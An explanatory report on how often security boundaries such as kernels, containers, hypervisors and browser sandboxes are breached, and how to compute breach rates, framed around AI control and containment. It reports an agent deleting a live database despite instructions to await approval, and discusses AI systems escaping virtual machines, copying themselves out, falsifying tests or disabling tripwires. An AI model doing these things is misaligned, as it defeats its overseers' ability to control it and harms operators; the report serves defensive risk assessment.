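# How often security boundaries are breached, and what that means for AI control

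## Enforcement boundaries, breaches and AI control

An enforcement boundary is a mechanism outside a program that limits what the program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. For example, a web browser keeps one site's code away from another site's data, and a cloud provider keeps one customer's programs away from another's. A breach occurs when something inside a boundary acts or reads beyond it without permission. Researchers began studying breaches around 1970, when military and university computers began to serve many users at once. Breaches now also matter to AI safety, because companies let AI models run commands on real computers, and some plans for doing so safely assume that a boundary will not be breached.

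### Limits inside a model and limits around it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI model that can read files, run commands and edit code on its own, to fix a failing test in an online shop's software. The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on the developer's laptop. The developer wants the agent to leave the shop's live customer database alone. The developer can write this into the instructions, and the company that built the model will also have trained it to respect such requests. Both limits depend on the model behaving as its developers intended. Alternatively, the developer can give the virtual machine no password for the database and no network route to it. A command aimed at the database then fails, whether the model issued it by mistake, because of malicious text in a file, or on purpose.

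Instructions do fail in practice. *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an agent that deleted a software company's live database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has limits of both kinds. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows. Users can also have the operating system confine the shell commands that the model issues, but Anthropic notes that the agent's own file tools and some helper programs run outside that sandbox. For sessions in which nobody approves each step, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore recommends putting the whole agent inside a container,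 a virtual machine or a sandbox around the entire process.

An agent can do harm even when a security boundary works. Anthropic warns that an agent with any outgoing network access can leak the data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project folder can alter the code in it. These actions are not breaches, because the boundary permits them, so a count of breaches leaves out some of the harm an agent could do.

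### The main types of boundary

Every boundary depends on a trusted computing base, the hardware and software whose failure could break the protection. The types of boundary differ mostly in what that base contains.

The operating system kernel is the core program that runs with full privileges on the processor and controls access to memory, files and devices. Ordinary programs have to request these from the kernel, which denies requests for anything the program's user isn't allowed to access. This boundary depends on all the code in the kernel, including the device drivers that run there, and on the processor, which separates privileged from ordinary operation.

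A process sandbox restricts the permissions the kernel gives one program, so the program cannot open most of the files its user can. A browser sandbox does the same for web page code, which runs in a process with very few permissions and must go through a more privileged part of the browser for anything else. Both sandboxes rely on the kernel, and the browser sandbox also relies on the privileged part of the browser.

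A container is an isolated workspace for programs that shares its host's operating system kernel. In *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, a bulletin from the US standards institute, Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain that a container image should hold only an application's own executables and libraries, and that the host's kernel supplies the rest. All the containers on a machine therefore depend on the same kernel, and the bulletin lists "escape" from a container among the threats the host should guard against.

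A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines (guests) on a physical machine (the host) and keeps them apart. Each guest has its own kernel, and processor features provide much of the isolation, as Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains. This isolation relies on the processor, the hypervisor, and the software that emulates disks and network cards for the guests.

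A hardware enclave works in the opposite direction, protecting the program inside it from the machine around it. The processor sets aside a region of memory that even the host's kernel cannot read, so a breach means that the host gets in. The enclave's security depends on the chip, the chip's internal software and the manufacturer's cryptographic keys.

A network filter controls which connections are allowed. In Claude Code, it is a proxy server outside the sandbox that, according to Anthropic, allows traffic only to approved domains. The filter's security depends on its own software, the people who wrote the list of domains, and the approved destinations, since any of those destinations might pass data on.

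An air gap is the absence of any network connection. Its security depends on the people who carry data in and out, the media they carry it on, and the equipment having no forgotten radio or cable.

Operators often stack these boundaries, for example by running a container inside a virtual machine behind a network filter. Stacking helps less when the layers depend on the same component. For example, when a sandboxed process runs inside a container, the sandbox and the container both depend on the same kernel.

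### The reference monitor

The standard test of a boundary's design comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a grid, with users and programs as rows, the things they might reach as columns, and the permitted actions (read, write, execute) in the cells.

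Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that could alter the check could also remove it.
- The system must always invoke it. If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

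Anderson then applied the requirements to a commercial system, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working for a user. The operating system therefore counted as part of the mechanism, and Anderson judged it, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too large to analyze completely. A similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the time.

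The same study reported that "tiger teams", groups whose job was to break into systems, had succeeded in every known attempt. But Anderson did not think a failed attempt would have shown much, because the result depends heavily on who is on the team. The system's security would still be unknown. Similarly, a boundary with no recorded breach may be strong, or few capable people may have tried to breach it.

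Software has since grown far beyond GCOS III. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) puts the Linux kernel, on which most containers depend, at over 43 million lines in July 2026. It had reached 40 million early in 2025, twice its size in 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025). By contrast, the research group Trustworthy Systems designed seL4, a minimal kernel, so that the group could prove its code correct.

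| Software | Role | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Minimal kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | Trustworthy Systems |
| Firecracker (2020) | Runs small virtual machines in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 lines | Amazon Science |
| GCOS III (1972) | Mainframe operating system | 200,000–300,000 instructions | Anderson |
| QEMU (2020) | General-purpose virtual machine software | Over 1.4 million lines | Amazon Science |
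| Linux 7.2 (2026) | Operating system kernel | Over 43 million lines | Linux Pro Magazine |

These figures are not directly comparable, because lines and instructions are different units. The Linux figure overstates how much code the users of any one machine have to trust, because much of the source consists of drivers for hardware that the machine does not have; the driver for AMD graphics chips alone runs to nearly 6.4 million lines. The Firecracker figure understates it, because Firecracker uses virtualization code in the Linux kernel, which its users also have to trust. Still, no reasonable adjustment brings a mainstream kernel down to a size that Anderson would have accepted.

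The code grows because customers expect their graphics cards, file systems and network devices to work, and each of these needs code. Amazon's engineers made Firecracker 96% smaller than QEMU partly by leaving out support for displays, USB and speakers, which short cloud jobs do not need. Amazon Science points out that software for desktop as well as cloud use has to keep this support.

Code size matters because checking code completely takes so much work. The strictest check is formal verification, which uses a computer-checkable mathematical proof to show that code meets a written specification. For seL4, Trustworthy Systems reported 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of verified C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Design, documentation, implementation and proof together took about 25 person-years. At the same ratio, a proof for all of Linux would be more than a billion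 lines long.

AI has changed this during 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove key security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. The size of the specification may therefore come to matter more than the size of the program in determining whether software is small enough to verify.

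Kernels are harder to verify, and the evidence for them is more limited. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that researchers and AI agents took 102 days to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. The proofs show, among other things, that the kernel does not crash, but they do not yet show that one process cannot leak data to another. Preventing such leaks is a large part of a security boundary's purpose. None of these three projects covers a full commercial kernel or hypervisor.

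### Flaws, exploits and records

When nobody has proved a boundary correct, the main evidence about it is its history, which is described in specialized terms. A flaw, or vulnerability, is an error in design or code that makes a breach possible. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a flaw to cause a breach. A patch is the software maker's fix for a flaw, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a flaw that somebody uses or demonstrates while the maker is unaware of it or has not yet fixed it. For example, if a researcher demonstrates a hypervisor flaw in May and the maker releases a patch in June, the flaw is a zero-day in May. By July it is a known flaw, but it still endangers every host without the patch.

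A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is an entry in the public catalogue that gives each disclosed software flaw an identifier. It is evidence that a flaw existed, but by itself it is no evidence that anyone used the flaw. Some breaches involve no flaw in the boundary's software. In a misconfiguration, somebody has set the boundary up wrongly or left it open, for instance by giving the shop developer's virtual machine a route to the live database. A misconfiguration will usually leave no CVE record, because the product worked as designed.

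### AI control and containment

AI control covers measures meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. CSET contrasts it with alignment, which aims to ensure that the system does not attempt harm in the first place, and says the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term in December 2023. Many of these measures come from ordinary computer security, such as logging what an agent does, capping its computing time, and granting it only the permissions its task requires.

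Some of these plans need containment, which means keeping an AI system's actions inside a chosen set of machines, files and network connections. A monitor can only flag actions that pass through the channel it watches. If an agent could start work on a machine where nobody keeps logs, even a very good monitor would miss that work, so Anderson's "always invoked" requirement applies here too. CSET suggests that a cap on the data leaving a data center would make it harder for an agent to copy itself elsewhere, because frontier models are very large files, but the cap helps only if the agent cannot get around it. Even a rule that an agent may propose code changes but not apply them depends on a boundary that stops it from applying them.

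*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) is an early statement of the problem. It considers laboratory tests of an artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability at most cognitive tasks, which might falsify its test results, hide copies of itself in devices or break into other computers. Babcock and his colleagues agreed with critics that containment is not a long-term solution, but wanted it as a tool for testing and developing systems with more robust safety properties. They thought other safeguards depended on containment. For example, a tripwire that shuts a system down when it behaves dangerously is of little use if the system can disable the tripwire. They also thought an air gap was insufficient, because disconnecting a system from the internet does not protect the tests, monitoring or hardware inside. They proposed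 combining several dissimilar mechanisms so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole.

Babcock and colleagues also searched the public CVE catalogue for common virtualization and sandboxing products. They found that critical flaws had been discovered within the previous two years in every major product they looked at, often enough to suggest that many more would follow. They concluded that there was no reason to expect any of these products to withstand an intelligence greater than ours. The search supports the modest claim that flaws in such products are common, but it does not show how often a flaw led to a breach, how the products compare, or how much effort each discovery took.

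An operator deciding whether to run a capable agent inside a particular hypervisor for the next year needs to estimate how likely that hypervisor's boundary is to fail during that year. Making that estimate from the public record requires a base rate, meaning how often boundaries have failed in a defined group of comparable cases.

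## Deciding what to count and computing a rate

To compute a base rate, an analyst divides the number of events by a measure of exposure, such as years or attempts. Two careful analysts can get very different answers for the same hypervisor because they may make different choices about what counts as an event, what to divide by, and which other products are comparable.

### Four kinds of event

People use "hacked" for at least four different events: a researcher reports a flaw, someone shows others a working exploit for it, an attacker uses an exploit against a real victim, or an attacker gets through the boundary of one particular deployment, such as the virtual machine on the shop developer's laptop.

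The count shrinks at each step from published flaw to harmed organization. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tracked flaws with CVE records published between January 2024 and March 2026 until late October 2026. There were 103,229 flaws across its four groups of software makers. About 4,700 (4.5%) had public exploit code by October, and 1,624 (1.6%) appeared in catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Counts for single deployments are harder to find, but *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Kenna that only 6% of exploited flaws ever affected more than one organization in 100. So even when attackers use a flaw, most organizations that run the software are not harmed by it.

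These steps do not always happen in order. Mosk notes that many flaws with public exploit code are never attacked, and that many attackers use code they never publish, so dividing 1,624 by 4,700 does not give the share of public exploits that attackers use. Attacks can also begin before a flaw is public. Among the exploited flaws in the products of 13 large US firms, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, attackers were already using 57% before they became public.

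Even specialists confuse the steps. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found that one of their data collectors had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack. This mistake accounted for 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. They also warn that a lack of evidence of exploitation does not prove that none occurred.

Counts of the same kind of event also differ. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found that about 2.5% of all CVE records had a public exploit on the code-sharing site GitHub. Mosk's 4.5% draws on four collections of published exploits and covers only recent flaws. For real attacks, the security firm VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000 published in 2025 (CyberScoop, *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*). Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood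 With EPSS*, puts the exploited share at about 5–7%. Because these estimates differ so much, a figure is of little use without its catalogue, its definition of exploitation and the length of time the flaws were tracked.

Which event to count depends on the question. An operator wants to know about breaches of their own deployment, but these are too rare to compute a rate from. Counts of real attacks are larger, but they depend on what attackers find worthwhile. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws with the best expected return, and the flaws they pass over may work just as well. An AI system trying to get out of a virtual machine would have to attack that one boundary rather than choose among many targets. Demonstrations by skilled people who set out to breach the boundary are therefore probably a closer comparison than real attacks.

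### What qualifies as a breach

The next step is to decide which incidents involve a security boundary. Software makers publish rules on this because they have to decide which reported flaws to fix. In its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. Microsoft lists ten boundaries and gives a goal for each. For example, a program without administrator rights must not be able to access or tamper with the kernel, and a guest on Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, must not be able to access or tamper with another guest. Microsoft generally intends to fix a flaw if it is severe enough and violates either a boundary or a security feature that Microsoft has promised to maintain.

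By default, Microsoft does not count a component as a security boundary unless the company names it as one. Windows Server Containers share the host's kernel, and Microsoft does not intend them to separate customers who may be hostile to each other. For that it recommends Hyper-V Isolated Containers, which fall under the virtual machine boundary. A count that follows Microsoft's rules could therefore miss some escapes from Windows Server Containers, even though an operator who relied on one would call an escape a breach. Microsoft also recognizes no boundary between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, because administrators can turn off security features and remove updates. An operator who gives an agent administrator rights on Windows should assume the agent can control the kernel, and needs another boundary around the whole system.

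Some protections, such as randomizing where programs sit in memory, make attacks harder without being boundaries. According to Microsoft, getting past such a protection poses no direct risk by itself, since the attacker still needs a flaw in a boundary or some other way in. Similarly, a way around the prompt that asks a Windows administrator to confirm an action is not a vulnerability under Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*. Counting these cases would overstate how often boundaries fail.

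Crashes are harder to classify. A guest that crashes its host has not necessarily read anything or run any commands there, so anyone counting escapes should count crashes separately. In its guidance on rating flaws, Microsoft treats a guest that can crash its host as having effectively defeated the virtualization boundary, which makes sense for a cloud provider because its other customers lose service.

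Vendors also change what they count as a security boundary. Microsoft added Windows Server Containers to its list of non-boundaries in January 2019 and added new boundaries in October 2024. If an analyst applies each year's definition to that year's flaws, the count can change even if the software hasn't. It is better to apply one definition to every year.

### Why misconfigurations need their own count

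Microsoft's criteria cover flaws in up-to-date, supported versions of Windows. That scope is reasonable for a company deciding what to fix, but it leaves out failures on machines whose owners have skipped updates or switched off a protection, which an operator also has to count.

Misconfigurations should not go in the same count as flaws. A flaw is present in every copy of the affected version, so one discovery can endanger all its users until they patch. A misconfiguration is specific to one deployment. For example, an open route from the shop developer's virtual machine to the live database doesn't make anyone else's virtual machine less secure. A hypervisor could go ten years without a known flaw while its users regularly made this mistake.

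The two problems also need different exposures. Flaws can be counted per product per year. Misconfigurations can be measured as the percentage of deployments with wrong settings, or the percentage of changes that introduce an error. Missing patches fall in between, since the operator has left the maker's flaw in place. They are worth recording as a third category because the operator can reduce that part of the risk by patching sooner. The operator can add the rates for each cause to get a total, but only after converting them to the same unit, such as breaches per deployment per year.

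### Choosing the exposure

The exposure is the denominator of the rate. StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval* defines an incidence rate as the number of events divided by the time at risk. "At risk" matters because a year in which nobody tried to breach a product adds to the denominator but provides almost no evidence about the product's strength.

| Exposure | Question the rate answers | Main weakness |
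|---|---|---|
| Product-years | How often does anyone breach this product in a year? | Includes years when few people tried |
| Staged attempts | How often does a prepared team succeed? | Teams may enter only when they expect to succeed |
| Sessions | How often does a program or agent get out during one run? | Most runs may include no attempt |
| Months of expert work | How much skilled effort does a breach take? | People seldom record hours spent on failures |

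Suppose researchers breached a hypervisor three times in ten years, and that this took 12 staged attempts and 60 months of expert work in total. The breach rate is then 0.3 per product-year, one per four attempts, or one per 20 months of work. All three figures are correct, but they can lead to very different predictions. If an AI system did the equivalent of 20 months of expert work on the boundary in a week, the rate per month of work would predict about one breach that week, while the rate per year would predict about one every 3.3 years.

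The number of published flaws is easy to find, but it can be a misleading denominator because it can change for reasons unrelated to attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compared the flaws newly known to be exploited with all the flaws published in the same period. The ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, even though exploitation had not declined. In the latest half-year, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% while the number of published flaws rose by 45%, so the lower ratio was not a sign of safer software.

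### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the group of cases chosen as comparable when a base rate is computed. Every product belongs to many reference classes, which can give quite different rates. The figures below are invented and extend the example of the hypervisor with three breaches in ten years.

| Reference class | Breaches | Product-years | Breaches per product-year |
|---|---|---|---|
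| The hypervisor's current major version | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The hypervisor, all versions | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| All server hypervisors | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| All isolation software, including browsers and containers | 150 | 200 | 0.75 |

The argument for counting a narrow class of events is that they are more relevant, since the current version may have dropped the code that caused older breaches. But narrow classes contain few events, and often none. A broad class provides more data, but much of it is less relevant. In Garrity's figures, for example, a third of the newly exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software used to publish websites. An attack on one of these usually has little to do with whether a hypervisor can confine a program.

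In Mosk's data, attackers had used 2.39% of the flaws in the products of the 13 large US firms by October 2026, against 1.42% for 26 other large firms outside China. The gap between the US firms and Chinese firms depends on how much time is allowed for evidence of an attack to appear. Within 90 days of publication, the US rate was three times the Chinese rate (1.83% against 0.61%), but by October 2026 it was only about one and a half times as high. For exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first evidence of an attack typically appeared 175 days after publication, while for the US firms it typically appeared on the day of publication, so part of the early gap came from how quickly somebody noticed the attacks.

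Choosing which class of products to count takes judgment. A sensible class groups products that are likely to fail for the same reasons, which usually means they have similar trusted code, get similar attention from skilled attackers and have their flaws reported in similar ways. Choosing the class before looking at the counts also helps, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to leave out an inconvenient product. If two classes seem reasonable, an analyst should report the rate for each.

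### Computing the rate and its uncertainty

With x events in an exposure of T, the estimated rate is

rate = x / T

Three breaches in ten product-years give 3 / 10 = 0.3 a year. Three is a small number, though, and a somewhat stronger or weaker product could easily have produced the same record. The usual way to express this is a Poisson interval. The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a given period when they happen independently and at a constant average rate. The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which three or more breaches would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. In general,

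lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2x) / 2T

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2x + 2) / 2T

where χ²(p; k) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls with probability p. Any spreadsheet can compute it. For the example, the limits are 1.24 / 20 and 17.53 / 20, or about 0.06 and 0.88 breaches a year. The data are compatible with one breach every 16 years and with nearly one a year.

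A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that produces intervals containing the true value 95% of the time, as a glossary from Idaho National Laboratory explains. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between these two numbers.

An operator usually wants a probability for a coming period. If the rate stays the same, the chance of at least one event in a time t is

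P = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

At 0.3 breaches a year, the chance of at least one breach in the next year is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. This is a little below 30% because some years would have more than one breach. Over three years, the chance rises to 59%. Putting the ends of the rate's interval into the formula gives a one-year chance of anywhere from 6% to 58%, and that range is a better answer than 26% alone. All of these are chances that someone, somewhere, breaches the product. The chance that an attacker breaches one particular company's copy could be much lower, or higher if that copy confines a program that keeps trying to get out.

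The interval covers only chance variation in the count. For all server hypervisors in the table, 12 breaches in 60 product-years give a range of 0.10 to 0.35 breaches per product-year. The range for all isolation software, the broadest class, is 0.63 to 0.88. This is the narrowest range relative to its rate, and it does not overlap the range for server hypervisors. More data makes the estimate for a class more precise, but it does not make the class more suitable.

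The formula also assumes that events are independent, but breaches tend to cluster. If one team found all three breaches in the example by studying a single component over a few weeks, it might be fairer to count them as one event. The rate would then be 0.1 a year, with an interval from about 0.003 to 0.56. Using the wrong dates can also create false clusters. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws listed 287 flaws on the day it launched in 2021. An analyst who treated listing dates as attack dates would wrongly see a surge in attacks that day.

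### When the count is zero

Many boundaries have no recorded breach, so their estimated rate is zero, which is rarely believable. Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that they use the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above roughly 30.

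The rule comes from finding the highest breach probability that would not make a clean record surprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. With 30 staged attempts and no breach, the limit is about 10% (9.5% exactly). A boundary that fails almost one time in ten would still survive all 30 attempts in about one series out of 20.

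The corresponding limit for a period of time T is 3/T. A hypervisor with no breach in ten product-years could have a true rate as high as 0.3 a year, the same as the best estimate for the hypervisor with three breaches. For the current version in the table, which covers only two years, the limit is 1.5 breaches a year, too high to be of much use.

The limit is a cautious figure, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits. Suppose an agent could get out through any of five components, and each has withstood 30 independent attempts. The rule of three gives a limit of 10% for each component, and adding the five limits gives 50%. But 30 clean attempts on each component amount to 30 clean tests of the whole arrangement, so the rule gives a limit of 10% for the whole arrangement too.

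*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar criticism and recommends using whatever else is known, on the grounds that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For a boundary, the obvious additional information is the record of similar products. One way to include it is to treat that record as a number of earlier breaches, a, in an earlier exposure, b, and add the product's own record to it:

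estimated rate = (a + x) / (b + T)

The analyst chooses larger values of a and b the more they trust the comparison. Server hypervisors in the example had 12 breaches in 60 product-years. An analyst who considers them only loosely comparable might scale this down to 2 in 10, which keeps the rate at 0.2 but gives it less weight. Adding the current version's two years without a breach makes the estimate 2 / 12, or about 0.17 breaches a year. Using the full 60 years gives 12 / 62, or about 0.19. Both estimates are more plausible than zero and far below the rule-of-three limit of 1.5.

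## Counting from vulnerability databases and reports of real attacks

The hypervisor with three breaches in ten years was an invented example. For a real product, an analyst has to count breaches from public records, which people keep for other reasons, mostly to tell customers what to patch. There is no standard yearly total of escapes from virtual machines or containers, so the analyst has to assemble one from catalogues of flaws, software makers' advisories and lists of flaws that attackers have used.

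### Catalogues of published flaws

The CVE catalogue is the broadest source. Many organizations, including most large software makers, can issue CVE records, each of which includes a short description of the flaw and the affected versions. NIST, the US standards institute, copies every record into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It once aimed to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every record, so that people could run searches such as finding every serious flaw in a particular hypervisor.

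NIST gave up that aim on April 15, 2026. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and that its staff could not keep up, even after adding details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. NIST still lists every record, but it now gives priority to flaws that could do the most widespread damage. It also set aside a backlog that had been building since early 2024. A search by product may therefore find fewer flaws in 2026 than in 2023 even if the software is no safer.

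Some flaws never get a CVE record. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, describes an attack tool that relied partly on a flaw in a remote-access product. The maker had fixed the flaw in March 2024 without issuing a CVE record, so a count of those records would have missed it.

### Advisories from software makers

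A CVE description is often too short to show whether a flaw lets a program cross a boundary. The software maker's advisory usually gives more detail, but each maker uses its own format.

The Xen Project, which develops an open-source hypervisor, states each flaw's impact in its advisories, such as whether a guest could take over the host or only crash it. This is close to what an analyst needs. Broadcom, which owns VMware, may cover several flaws and products in one advisory, so counting advisories undercounts flaws. Broadcom also notes when it has evidence of attacks.

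Microsoft publishes an entry for each flaw and marks the ones that attackers have used, but it sorts flaws into broad types such as "elevation of privilege", which covers both an ordinary program gaining administrator rights and a guest reaching its host. In January 2025, for example, attackers were already using three flaws with Hyper-V in their names when Microsoft fixed them. Microsoft's entries described attackers gaining full rights on a Windows machine and did not mention a guest reaching its host. A search for the hypervisor's name would have added three events that probably do not belong in a count of escapes.

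Counting container escapes from runc's security advisories alone gives too low a number. Docker and many other container systems use runc to start containers, and its maintainers publish advisories for flaws in runc itself. A program can also escape its container through a flaw in the shared kernel, and the record for that flaw may not mention containers, so it is hard to tell how many flaws the count misses.

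### Lists of flaws that attackers have used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of exploited flaws so that federal agencies know what to fix first. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE record, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and owners can do something about it. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), a June 2026 directive requires federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether an attacker has already got in.

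VulnCheck's list is longer because the company accepts evidence from more sources. In 2025, more than 100 organizations were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw, according to VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026). Both lists count flaws, not victims, so a flaw that attackers used against one company counts the same as one they used against ten thousand.

In Google's narrower yearly reviews, Charrier and colleagues count only zero-days, which they define as flaws that attackers used before a patch was publicly available. They counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The fall in 2024 and the rise in 2025 are small enough to be chance, because even if the true rate had stayed at 89 a year, the count would typically have varied by about nine in either direction.

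These sources give at least four totals for the flaws that attackers used in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list that year, but only 47.7% of them had 2025 identifiers. The rest were older flaws for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in 2025. The remaining total comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which Greig (2026) summarized in *Google*.

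| Flaws in 2025 | What the total covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Flaws that attackers used before a patch was public | Charrier and colleagues |
| 127 | Flaws disclosed in 2025 that attackers used, by Google's count | Greig |
| 422 | Flaws published in 2025 that attackers used, by VulnCheck's count | CyberScoop |
| 884 | Flaws of any age with first evidence of an attack in 2025 | VulnCheck |

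The totals of 127 and 422 are defined in nearly the same way, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the evidence that Google and VulnCheck each see and accept. A boundary's estimated breach rate could differ by a similar factor depending on which list an analyst uses.

### Building a count for one boundary

The work goes more smoothly in a fixed order:

1. Write down what counts as a crossing. For a hypervisor, a program in a guest runs commands on the host or in another guest, or reads their memory. For a container, a program inside does the same to the host or to another container. For a kernel, a program without administrator rights takes control of the kernel. For a browser sandbox, code from a web page runs outside its restricted process.
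2. Choose the products and the dates before looking at any totals.
3. Read every advisory for those products and sort the flaws into crossings, crashes and everything else.
4. Group flaws that only work together, and count each group as one way across.
5. Look up each flaw in the CISA and VulnCheck lists and in Google's reviews, and note the earliest evidence of an attack.

Flaws should be grouped by breach because attackers often need several flaws for one breach. Charrier and colleagues found 15 zero-days in mobile operating systems in 2025, up from 9 in 2024. They attribute the rise partly to attacks that combined three or more flaws to reach a single goal, and partly to researchers recovering more of these combinations in full. Stronger protection can therefore raise the number of flaws recorded, because each breach requires more of them. Counting flaws would then make the software look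 less secure even if the number of breaches had not changed.

The table below applies these steps to 2025, the latest full year. No boundary has a published total of disclosed crossings, so the second column gives the closest available figure. The Linux figure comes from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions and posts as gregkh.

| Boundary | Disclosed flaws that allow a crossing | Flaws that attackers are known to have used | Source |
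|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | No published total; 3 in Broadcom's ESXi advisory of March | 3, all from that advisory | Broadcom |
| Container | No published total; 3 that runc's maintainers disclosed in November | None reported at disclosure | runc's maintainers |
| Operating system kernel | No published total; 2,421 Linux records of all kinds | No kernel total; 39 zero-days across operating systems | gregkh; Charrier and colleagues |
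| Browser sandbox | No published total | 5 | Charrier and colleagues |

The rows are not comparable, because the hypervisor and container rows cover one product each and the figure of 39 includes flaws in parts of an operating system outside the kernel. The zero for containers may understate the risk of escape, since some of the kernel flaws that attackers used in 2025 might also have let a program out of a container.

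The browser figure is the closest to a real count of crossings. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of Google's 90 zero-days, which is at most eight. Charrier and colleagues describe five sandbox escapes, all of which went through parts of the operating system or software for the device's hardware rather than a general flaw in the browser's own sandbox. Google's analysts may have filed some of these under operating systems, so a count of browser flaws alone could miss escapes from browsers. Five events in one year give a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 11.7 a year for all major browsers together.

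### The ESXi attacks of 2025

ESXi is VMware's hypervisor for servers, and many companies run most of their internal systems on it. At the start of 2025, no team had ever won a prize for breaching it at Pwn2Own, a long-running hacking contest.

On March 4, 2025, Broadcom published an advisory for three flaws in ESXi and related products, and said it had information suggesting that attackers had already used them. Microsoft's threat intelligence team had reported all three. CISA added them to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities the same day. The first Pwn2Own win against ESXi came that May.

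Attackers may have had the escape for much longer. In January 2026 the security firm Huntress described an ESXi attack kit, found during an intrusion, that probably used the same three flaws. Dates in the kit's files suggested that its makers were working on it by February 2024, more than a year before Broadcom's advisory. If so, an analyst who checked the public record in mid-2024 would have found no sign of the escape, although at least one group already had a working version or was close to one.

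The case also shows that the count depends on what is being counted. It produced three CVE records, one advisory and, as far as public evidence shows, one method of escape. Broadcom did not publish the number of victims. An analyst could reasonably count it as one breach of ESXi in 2025, but not three, and should date it to 2024 if Huntress is right about the kit. Charrier and colleagues see the continued attacks on VMware's products as a sign that attackers highly value virtualization platforms.

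### How the Linux kernel project changed its counting

The number of CVE records for the Linux kernel rose steeply in 2024, mainly because of a new rule about who issues them. Other organizations had issued them until February of that year, when the kernel project took over for its own code. The project became the third-largest issuer of CVE records in 2024 and the largest in 2025, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*.

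Jones (2024), a member of the team that assigns CVE numbers to kernel changes, describes the process in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*. Three people reviewed every change to the stable kernel and voted on it. A change got a CVE number if all three voted yes, and a second review if two did. In the first four months, they reviewed 16,514 changes and gave CVE numbers to 863 of them, about 5%. They later withdrew 65 of those numbers after outsiders objected.

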